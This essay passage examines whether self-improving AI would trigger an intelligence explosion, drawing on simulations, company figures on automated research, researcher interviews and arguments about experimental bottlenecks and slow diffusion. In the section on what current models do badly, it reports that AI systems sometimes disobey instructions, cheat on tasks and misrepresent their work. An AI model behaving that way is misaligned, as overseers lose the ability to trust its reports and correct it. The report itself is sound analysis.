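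The 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks that take people longer than four hours. When Tadepalli includes every task longer than one hour, AI takes over the remaining work much more slowly. But capability returns would still be about 1.4 with the other inputs unchanged, so the finding that efficiency is the tighter limit holds.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from the published ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. In 37%, capability returns were high enough but efficiency returns were not. In 7% the reverse was true, and in the last 7% both fell short. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the existing estimates.

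The rate of efficiency progress has the most influence on whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove only 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Estimates of software progress differ widely. Prices for running open models at a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for better hardware, suggest that software efficiency more than triples each year. However, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the innovations that help equally at every scale together raise efficiency by only about 9% a year. Used alone, the first estimate would give efficiency returns of 1.36 and the second 0.1. Tadepalli's 1.07 is a weighted average that includes both, and lowering it by about 6% would prevent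 an explosion in the model.

### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI can observe the loop directly, and both have published figures on it. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and the company's later reports, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: code that each engineer adds per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) |
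| Anthropic: share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic: share of research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Anthropic: how often Claude made a better research decision than a human researcher | 50% (2025 models) | 64% (April 2026) |
| OpenAI: share of research compute used to run coding models internally | Level of early 2026 | 100 times as high (July 2026) |

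The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is the most striking figure, since it covers whole pieces of work rather than lines of code. It is also hard to check. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by staff time, but it published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use this work. OpenAI's figure shows how much it is willing to spend on AI labour, which suggests the labour is useful, but a 100-fold rise could start from almost nothing.

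In September 2026 OpenAI published a post about its progress in accelerating research. Fortune (2026) calls the post an unusually detailed picture of how far a leading company has automated AI research. OpenAI also admitted in the post that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

### Why higher productivity is not the same as faster progress

All the figures in the table describe how much work people and AI systems do. The strength of the loop depends on how quickly the models improve, and a gain in productivity can produce a much smaller gain in that speed.

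People may misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In an early-2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 real tasks done by 16 experienced programmers, and found that the tools slowed them down. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people still find it hard to judge their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic's February risk report used a staff survey and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample, the survey's wording, and earlier research in which people gave poorly calibrated answers to similar questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. When METR surveyed technical workers more widely, they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic.

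Even an accurate answer may cover only the tasks for which people use AI. They may also use it for extra work they would otherwise have skipped, such as another chart or a small internal tool. Writing a program in an hour instead of a week saves nearly a week only if someone needed the program.

Progress may also be limited by something other than researchers' productivity. Suppose Anthropic's researchers really are four times as productive. In Davidson and Houlden's simple model, software progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast if the gain is like having four times as many researchers, and twice as fast if it is like having researchers who think four times as fast. If better software provides half of AI progress and more compute provides the rest, overall progress would be only 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast.

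Thomas Kwa of METR uses Anthropic's eightfold rise in code to test how much researchers' other work limits their output of code. Suppose coding once took half of their time, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding would then only double their output of code, because they could spend at most twice as much time on the other work. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that plentiful code can partly replace other kinds of work or that much of the new code has little value. One reader of Kwa's post describes a company where cheaper code lets staff test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

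### The figures that are missing

Better estimates would need figures that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms improve inside each company, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how the company divides its research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Companies publish almost nothing about the cost of running these systems, so Cunningham and colleagues had to assume it is still a small share of research spending.

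Estimates of how much compute goes to experiments differ widely. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much compute as training. Josh You, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The 90% includes all training that did not directly shape a released model, which may explain part of the gap.

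As an easy first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would have the usual weaknesses of a survey. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report key figures to governments and independent auditors, because voluntary reports are incomplete and uneven.

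Chan and colleagues judge from the evidence so far that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

### What current models still do badly

AI systems have already carried out whole research projects. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. In another case, AI systems working on their own found better solutions to a problem in AI safety than human experts had.

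But current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so people have to step in. False reports are particularly bad for a self-improvement loop, because a company that believes one may keep a change that made its model worse.

The gains from AI that works on algorithms by itself may also run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues say many people have observed this informally. Some parts of AI software have little room left to improve. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model on its chips already reaches 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. A burst of such improvements could look like the start of an explosion and then fade.

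Chan and colleagues note that success on benchmarks does not always make people more productive either. This weakens the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which measures capabilities with an index of benchmarks. If two models with the same score differ in usefulness, one more point on the index does not always raise research productivity by the same amount, and a company could cross the threshold with one model and miss it with the other.

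### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path to this automation, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then handles parts of research projects, and finally completes whole research cycles.

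The researchers interviewed disagreed about what would follow. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but in 16 interviews researchers raised doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits. Eleven mentioned compute and five mentioned data. Fifteen researchers distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two expected AI to come up with ideas easily but have difficulty telling which ones are good.

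Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. One academic said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have to impress investors, and company researchers acknowledged that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies.

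The interviews don't show how common these opinions are, because most of the 182 researchers Field and colleagues invited did not take part. They also took place in August and September 2025, before most of the changes in the companies' figures. One interviewee suggested watching for AI that could complete 40-hour tasks, which was perhaps five doublings away at the time. By April 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was beating human researchers on some optimisation problems even when the humans had 40 hours, though models still failed many complex debugging problems.

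Forecasts differ just as widely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median AI expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median among superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, was 8%.

More recent trends point to faster automation. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

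Davidson and Houlden's comparison shows that predictions of how far and how fast an explosion would go differ even more. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would make algorithms more than about ten times as efficient, while Davidson and Houlden expect a gain of at least several factors of ten. Bostrom thinks AI could plausibly go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland expect AI to take about eight months to go from matching the best programmers to far surpassing the best AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that.

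## From faster AI research to faster science

Most of the estimates so far concern progress in AI itself. Longer lives, abundance and space settlement need progress in biology, energy, manufacturing and spaceflight. Writers who trace all three to self-improving AI usually assume that faster AI research will speed up these fields too. That assumption could be wrong if AI gets better at improving its own algorithms without getting much better at anything else, or if it gets better at every kind of thinking but experiments still take as long as they do now.

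### Narrow and broad ability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI's narrow ability, which is skill at improving AI algorithms, from its broad ability, which is whatever makes it useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow ability. If better algorithms make AI better at finding the next improvement, the loop can accelerate even if AI becomes no more useful in a laboratory.

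How much other fields gain depends on how strongly better algorithms raise broad ability. In simplified form:

growth of broad ability = p × growth of algorithmic efficiency

Here p is the percentage gain in broad ability when algorithms become 1% more efficient. If efficiency grows by 40% a year and p is 0.5, broad ability grows by 20% a year. If the loop then doubles efficiency growth to 80% a year but p falls to 0.25, broad ability still grows by 20% a year, so faster AI research has not sped up anything else.

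Cunningham and colleagues give a reason why p might fall. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so larger training runs may be enough to make AI superhuman at optimising algorithms. Other practical skills may depend on data that nobody has collected, and better algorithms alone may not make up for the missing data.

The boundary between the two abilities is less sharp than in the model. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration could plausibly cover many tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. It could also spread, because an AI system working only to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help most where data is scarce. In September 2026, they considered a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They thought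 a narrow one might solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics and produce new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields moved slowly.

### Kelly's objection

Even AI with broad ability would have to wait for experiments. This is Kelly's main objection to "thinkism", his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that physicists a thousand times as smart as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without measurements from a collider. A treatment for ageing would need many generations of experiments on living organisms.

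Kelly's conclusion is milder than his tone suggests. He has no doubt that a superhuman AI would speed up science, and he hopes it would do so significantly, but he rejects the idea that discoveries would arrive within days. Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect a century of progress in twenty years.

### If thinking took no time

Suppose researchers spend ten years on a project, eight of them thinking (including reading, designing experiments and analysing results) and two waiting for experiments to finish. If AI reduces the thinking time to zero, the project takes two years, which is five times as fast. More intelligence can't speed it up further unless it also shortens the experiments. The same fivefold limit applies to AI research if people must do 20% of the tasks and other tasks can't replace them.

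In general, if thinking takes up a share s of the time and becomes k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

For the project that is 80% thinking, AI that thinks ten times as fast as people achieves most of the possible time savings. The project takes 2.8 years with that AI and just over two years with AI that thinks a million times as fast as people. An intelligence explosion would add little unless the extra intelligence were used to shorten the experiments.

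Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept this arithmetic. In an online supplement to the book, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes because of the hour in the shop.

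The limit applies to how long one project takes, but a field can also run more projects at once. If it had enough AI researchers and laboratories to run 100 of these projects side by side, it would finish 100 every two years instead of one every ten, 500 times the rate. This works only if the projects are independent. Five projects that each need the previous one's result would still take ten years, however many laboratories there were.

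### Which replies remove the delay

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smart enough researcher would look for ways around slow tests rather than sit idle while they ran. Their suggestions affect the waiting time in different ways.

| Reply | Effect on the wait | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Get more from existing data | Removes it | The data already contains the answer |
| Simulate the experiment | Removes it for later questions | Someone has checked the simulator against reality |
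| Choose better experiments | Fewer rounds, each as long as before | Earlier results help to choose the next experiment |
| Run many experiments at once | One round in place of several | The experiments don't depend on one another's results |
| Find a faster test | Shorter rounds | The faster test is reliable enough |
| Build something that works whichever theory is right | Removes it | There are only a few possibilities, and covering them all is affordable |

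The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which comes from the immune system of bacteria, is an example of unused data in biology. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay, biologists had known about that part of the immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Smarter researchers might have saved many of those years, though they would still have needed experiments to make the tool work.

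Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and found that its gravity bent their light as Einstein had predicted. By Yudkowsky and Soares's count, this first test on new data took eight years to arrive. They argue that the wait didn't delay real progress, because the theory already explained a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Scientists gave Einstein less credit for this because the measurements of Mercury were older than the theory.

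The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein first calculated how far starlight would bend. His answer was half the correct value, and he corrected it in 1915 by completing the theory, before anyone had measured the effect. In this case, thinking and old data did remove a delay. But astronomers had already measured Mercury's orbit very precisely, and a few equations describe gravity. Biologists have no comparable equations for how cells age, and Kelly complains that they also lack much of the data.

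Simulation works best where people understand the underlying rules. AI can sometimes learn to control a robot entirely in simulation because the mechanics of moving parts are well understood. Cells are harder to simulate accurately, but researchers have to do most of the slow checking against real cells only once. A good simulator could then answer thousands of questions without further waiting, as long as the questions resembled the cases already checked.

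Running experiments in parallel can save years. If biologists want to test ten drugs on mice and each test takes six months, they need five years to do the tests one after another but only six months to do them side by side. Running experiments in parallel helps much less when each result determines the next experiment. Suppose a study has three rounds and each round can turn out in ten ways. To do all three at once, the biologists would have to run ten versions of the second experiment and 100 of the third, and nearly all of them would be wasted.

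Choosing experiments better reduces the number of rounds needed, but not how long each round takes. Yudkowsky and Soares note that engineers already work this way on space probes. Because launches are so expensive, they fit as many experiments as they can into each probe and think everything through beforehand, whereas programmers, who can test a change in seconds, just try things.

Some of their other suggestions are more speculative, such as a bacterium that makes many different drugs, or one that takes instructions by radio from a fast-thinking AI. Either might greatly shorten later experiments, but developing it would first require experiments of its own.

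### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists use the term "marginal return" for how much more a business or a country produces with a little more of one input. More pilots, for instance, do little for an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei proposes to treat intelligence in the same way and to ask, for each task, how much being smarter helps and how soon. He lists five things that can limit progress once intelligence is plentiful:

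- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machines take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only slightly further ahead.
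- **People.** Laws, habits and fears can hold back technology that works, as with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time, though not physical laws. AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish things that now require experiments on live animals, or to get a bigger particle accelerator built sooner.

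He then applies the idea to biology. He assumes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct laboratory work. By his estimate, biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, and these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thinks this AI could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many, including CRISPR, could have come years earlier, and many began as small projects with little funding. Most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel.

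From this, Amodei guesses that AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. The guess assumes that the rest of biology keeps up. If major discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace, biology overall moves 5.5 times as fast. Five to ten years would then bring about 28 to 55 years of progress. Amodei answers that most other work in biology follows from the major discoveries, but some of it, such as long studies of patients, has its own delays.

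Amodei is very sceptical that AI could bring 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are consistent because experiments take time but can run side by side. One year is too short for the necessary rounds of trial and error, but ten may be long enough, and the number of discoveries then depends on how many projects run at once.

Self-improvement plays a minor part in this forecast. Amodei thinks AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because things other than intelligence will come to limit science. His estimate doesn't require AI more powerful than the AI he assumes, but self-improvement could still greatly affect when that AI arrives.

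The AI researcher François Chollet has a more radical doubt, discussed on the economics blog Noahpinion. He conjectures that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, even before anything else becomes scarce. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value, so raising it is like making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. A nearly round ball has little room to improve. If Chollet is right, later rounds of self-improvement would add little to science even with unlimited laboratories, though more copies of the AI would still help.

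### A century of progress in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a numerical case for a similar speed-up across all technology in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. It has four steps:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the research effort that AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, because models were becoming about ten times as efficient and the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5-fold.
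2. At some point, AI will contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. From then on, total research effort will grow at roughly AI's pace.
3. To fit a century of technological progress into ten years, research effort must grow about 600-fold in that time.
4. Even on cautious assumptions, AI research effort would grow about ten million-fold.

The 600 comes from Jones's equation, applied to technology as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, so the ratio λ/β is about 0.31, far lower than most estimates for AI software. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology then improves by 0.31 × 4%, or 1.25% a year. To make it improve ten times as fast straight away, research effort must jump by a factor of

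10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5

since some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort must also grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years that is another factor of 29, and 21.5 × 29 is roughly 620.

They compare this with two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human researchers:

| Growth over ten years | Conservative | Aggressive |
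|---|---|---|
| Training compute | None | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10⁷-fold |
| Compute for running AI | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10⁷-fold | 10¹⁴-fold |

Only the aggressive scenario includes a software feedback loop, but MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the conservative one would still bring more than 300 years of progress in ten years. They think a growing number of AI researchers would be enough to produce a century of progress in a decade, without an intelligence explosion.

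The conservative scenario may still involve some recursive self-improvement, since AI that matches human researchers would presumably do part of the work of making algorithms 10,000 times as efficient. But even with no improvement in algorithms, the growth in compute would multiply the number of AI researchers by 1,000, which is more than 620. That case is close to the earlier thought experiment about AI that copies itself but never improves, though some of the extra compute would probably come from better chip designs.

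So far the calculation treats research as pure thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version in which laboratories, equipment and physical work have a weight of 30%, based on their share of research spending. If these don't grow at all, thinking must increase about 7,000-fold, and they use 10,000 to be cautious. Copying alone would then fall short, but the conservative scenario exceeds the requirement by a factor of 1,000.

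That margin is less safe than it looks, because this version assumes that thinking can always make up for missing laboratories (σ = 1). If σ were 0.5, with the same 30% weight and no new laboratories, unlimited thinking would raise research effort only 3.3-fold. Without new laboratories, no amount of thinking could produce the 600-fold increase if σ were below about 0.84. The number of laboratories would grow, since they would become far more valuable, but only as fast as people or robots could build them.

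In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss another problem, which they credit to Trammell. Extra researchers may first do the work that they can divide up, until almost everything left depends on experiments that must be run one after another. To represent this, MacAskill and Moorhouse let the growth rate of technology rise with the logarithm of research effort. A ten million-fold increase in effort then raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, but only by the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, growth averages about 10.6% a year, and the decade brings about 70 years of progress instead of 300. This version also leaves out the tendency for ideas to get harder to find.

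MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century's progress in a decade is more likely than not, partly because overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, they argue, fast enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for it. But if medicine stood still, a higher average wouldn't help a person who hopes to live longer. The average could also rise less than they suggest because, as they note, a field's share of the economy can shrink when it becomes much more productive, and further gains there then count for less.

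### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and MacAskill and Moorhouse listed it in 2025 among the fields that AI would speed up most. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how quickly this happened. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem solved by such a model. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. A month later it released hundreds of results at once.

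On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Few people had expected a proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that one might come with AI's help in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

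Williams says that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's on November 20. This was only six months after the Erdős result.

Checking a proof can also take very little time. Alpöge wrote the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it one day after its release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the proof. Biologists have no comparably fast way to check a new theory of ageing.

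Understanding the proof will take much longer. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. The delay matters because knowing that the hypothesis is true adds little by itself. Mathematicians had assumed it for decades, and hundreds of papers already explore its consequences. Other fields are more likely to benefit from new methods in the proof, once a person or an AI can apply them.

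The amount of human help also varied. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to the coverage that Torres summarises. So although the Riemann proof solved a far more famous problem, it is weaker evidence than the October results that AI can do research by itself.

These successes fit the forecast by Cunningham and colleagues, but they don't explain why other fields move more slowly. Mathematics differs from biology in two ways at once, because it needs no experiments and a computer can check the answers. If the need for experiments is slowing biology, more laboratories would let AI speed it up, but they would help less if AI has only narrow ability, because it would be poor at deciding how to use them.

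A better test would use tasks that need no laboratory but cannot be checked automatically. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Slow experiments could not explain that failure, so it would suggest that the AI's abilities are narrow.

### Speed-ups in experimental science

The clearest measured case in biology is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. That is about 1,500 hours per structure, and finishing in 80 years would have taken nearly two million full-time workers. The estimate therefore shows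 how much labour AlphaFold saved more reliably than it shows how much sooner biology reached any particular goal.

AlphaFold mostly removed a delay by learning from protein structures that experimenters had already measured. Its predictions don't explain why a protein folds as it does. Experiments also reveal more than its predictions do about the smaller molecules that attach to a protein, which matters when designing drugs. Finding a structure is only one step in a longer project. If it took 10% of the time needed to develop a drug, removing it would make the project only 1.1 times as fast, since the other steps, such as clinical trials, would take as long as before.

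Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Human Genome Project as an example of what intelligent people can do about slow experiments. Planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. The researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. At that pace, the whole map would have taken less than four years, but the project took 13 because the researchers did not have those methods at the start. AI might have helped them develop the methods sooner, though they would still have had to test them in the laboratory.

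Neither speed-up came from self-improving AI. People developed the sequencing methods, and AlphaFold is a specialised program that does not design its own successors.

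## Research at human pace

People developed AlphaFold and the new sequencing methods through research at human pace, meaning research whose speed depends on human work, real-world experiments and institutions, even if it uses AI as a tool. If self-improvement stalls, or makes little difference outside AI companies, future progress will have to come the same way. Economists have measured how much research it takes to keep progress going, and their results suggest that in that case some technologies might never be developed, rather than just being delayed.

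### The same progress from more and more researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared growth in several fields with the amount of research behind it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so that higher pay would not count as more research. They then divided the growth rate of each field's output, such as chip density or crop yield, by the number of researchers. By this measure, if growth stays at 2% a year while the number of researchers doubles, each researcher has become half as productive.

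Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip makers kept up this pace from the early 1970s until 2014, but by the end they needed 18 times as many researchers. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate halved roughly every ten years.

The pattern in farming is similar. American corn and soybean yields rose fairly steadily between 1969 and 2009, while research on better seeds for the two crops grew about 23-fold. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues estimated how many years of life each published clinical trial on cancer saved per 100,000 people. The figure rose for about a decade, then fell from more than eight years in 1985 to just over one in 2006. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) cites an even steeper fall for new drugs. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars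 of research (adjusted for inflation) in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

Research productivity across the economy halves every 13 years, a figure that *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) quotes from Bloom and colleagues. To keep growth steady, a country would have to increase its research effort twofold every 13 years, or 200-fold in a century.

These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. In 1971 a leading chip had about 2,300 transistors, so doubling that meant adding 2,300. By 2014 it meant adding billions. Measured by transistors added, each researcher achieved far more in 2014 than in 1971. Percentages are the natural measure for economic growth, but they are less useful for estimating how long it takes to reach a fixed goal such as curing a disease.

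Research also gets harder for more than one reason. The economist Benjamin Jones blames the "burden of knowledge". As knowledge in a field accumulates, newcomers must study longer before they can add to it. AI can absorb a large literature quickly, so it might escape this problem. Thorstad agrees but thinks most of the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. Once the easy fish near the surface have been caught, even a better angler has to go after deeper fish that are harder to fool.

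### If the number of researchers falls

In Charles Jones's equation, technology's long-run growth rate is r times that of the research workforce, and Bloom and colleagues' estimates put r at about a third for technology in general. Growth in the United States has been much faster than this implies, at about 2% a year, because other factors also rose, such as years of schooling and the share of people who do research. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* points to a rough calculation that attributes 1.7 of those 2 percentage points to such factors, which are temporary because neither years of schooling nor the share of people doing research can rise forever.

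That leaves population growth, which may not last either. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, notes that women must have slightly more than two children on average to keep a population constant. In United Nations figures from 2019, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Jones asked what happens in the standard growth models if the world's population shrinks forever. In his simplified version everyone has ideas while they work, so fewer people means fewer ideas. Income per person then approaches a ceiling:

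ceiling = today's income × (1 + g/(rη))^(1/β)

Here g is today's growth rate, η is the rate at which the population shrinks, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If g and η are both 1% a year, r is a third and β is 3, the ceiling is 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times today's income. Other plausible values raise it to about 1.9 times. With the first set of values, growth falls below 0.3% a year within 50 years. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, because living standards stop rising while the population gradually disappears.

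If the population stays constant, income has no such ceiling. With the same values, it would reach 1.6 times today's level after a century and keep growing, though ever more slowly.

A shrinking population can turn a delay into a permanent loss. Suppose an effective treatment for ageing requires technology twice as advanced as today's, in the sense of Jones's equation. With the values above, a constant population would get the treatment after about 230 years, and one that shrank by 0.1% a year would get it after about 270. If the population shrank by more than about 0.43% a year, technology would level off below twice today's level, and the treatment would never arrive. Research would never formally end, but it would "effectively cease", so Bostrom's technological completion conjecture would no longer apply.

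Nobody can predict fertility over centuries. One reason it might recover, Jones notes, is that groups with many children could become a larger share of the population. In Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, for example, women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. Jones also studied a model in which parents choose how many children to have. In this model, population and income can both grow forever if society adopts the best policy soon enough, but if it waits too long, even the best possible decisions from then on may not be enough to escape the Empty Planet.

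AI could also replace the missing researchers without improving itself. With copies of an AI as good as a human researcher, research would no longer depend on population size, as long as people kept building computers to run them. The permanent loss would therefore happen only if the population kept shrinking and AI never became a good enough substitute for human researchers.

### AI as normal technology

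Even with plenty of researchers, people and institutions may take decades to make use of what they discover. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, built an account of AI on this idea in an essay of April 2025, *AI as Normal Technology*, which they are expanding into a book. "Normal" does not mean minor. They compare AI with electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but over decades, because a new capability has to pass through several stages before it changes much. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example for each stage:

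| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Research, which needs feedback from real use |
| Innovation, or turning methods into products | An AI code editor | The gap between what a model can do and what a product does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals who create simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn new ways of working |
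| Adaptation, also called diffusion | Extreme personalisation of software | Changes to organisations, laws and habits |

Adaptation is usually the slowest stage. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the consequences of not modernising it have become obvious. A smarter computer would not help much, because the people in charge have to agree on a replacement and pay for it.

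In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology has already made efficient, while the bottleneck is a regulation or some other outside constraint. In law and science, they say, competition can also use up the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can write ten times as many documents, the judge has more to read and the case may take longer.

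They apply the same reasoning to self-improvement, which they do not expect to lead to superintelligence because AI cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. However, they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 this exception was part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct and useful unless or until there is a discontinuity, though he also explained why he was "not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement".

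### Slow adoption as evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, how often and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

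Some of these barriers fell quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began to choose the type of model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically without anyone having to learn anything or change a law. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but had only about 200 million a year later. Growth then picked up, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced 800 million weekly users in October 2025. These examples suggest that early adoption can be fast when a product requires little of its users, but we can't infer from them how quickly a hospital or a government can reorganise.

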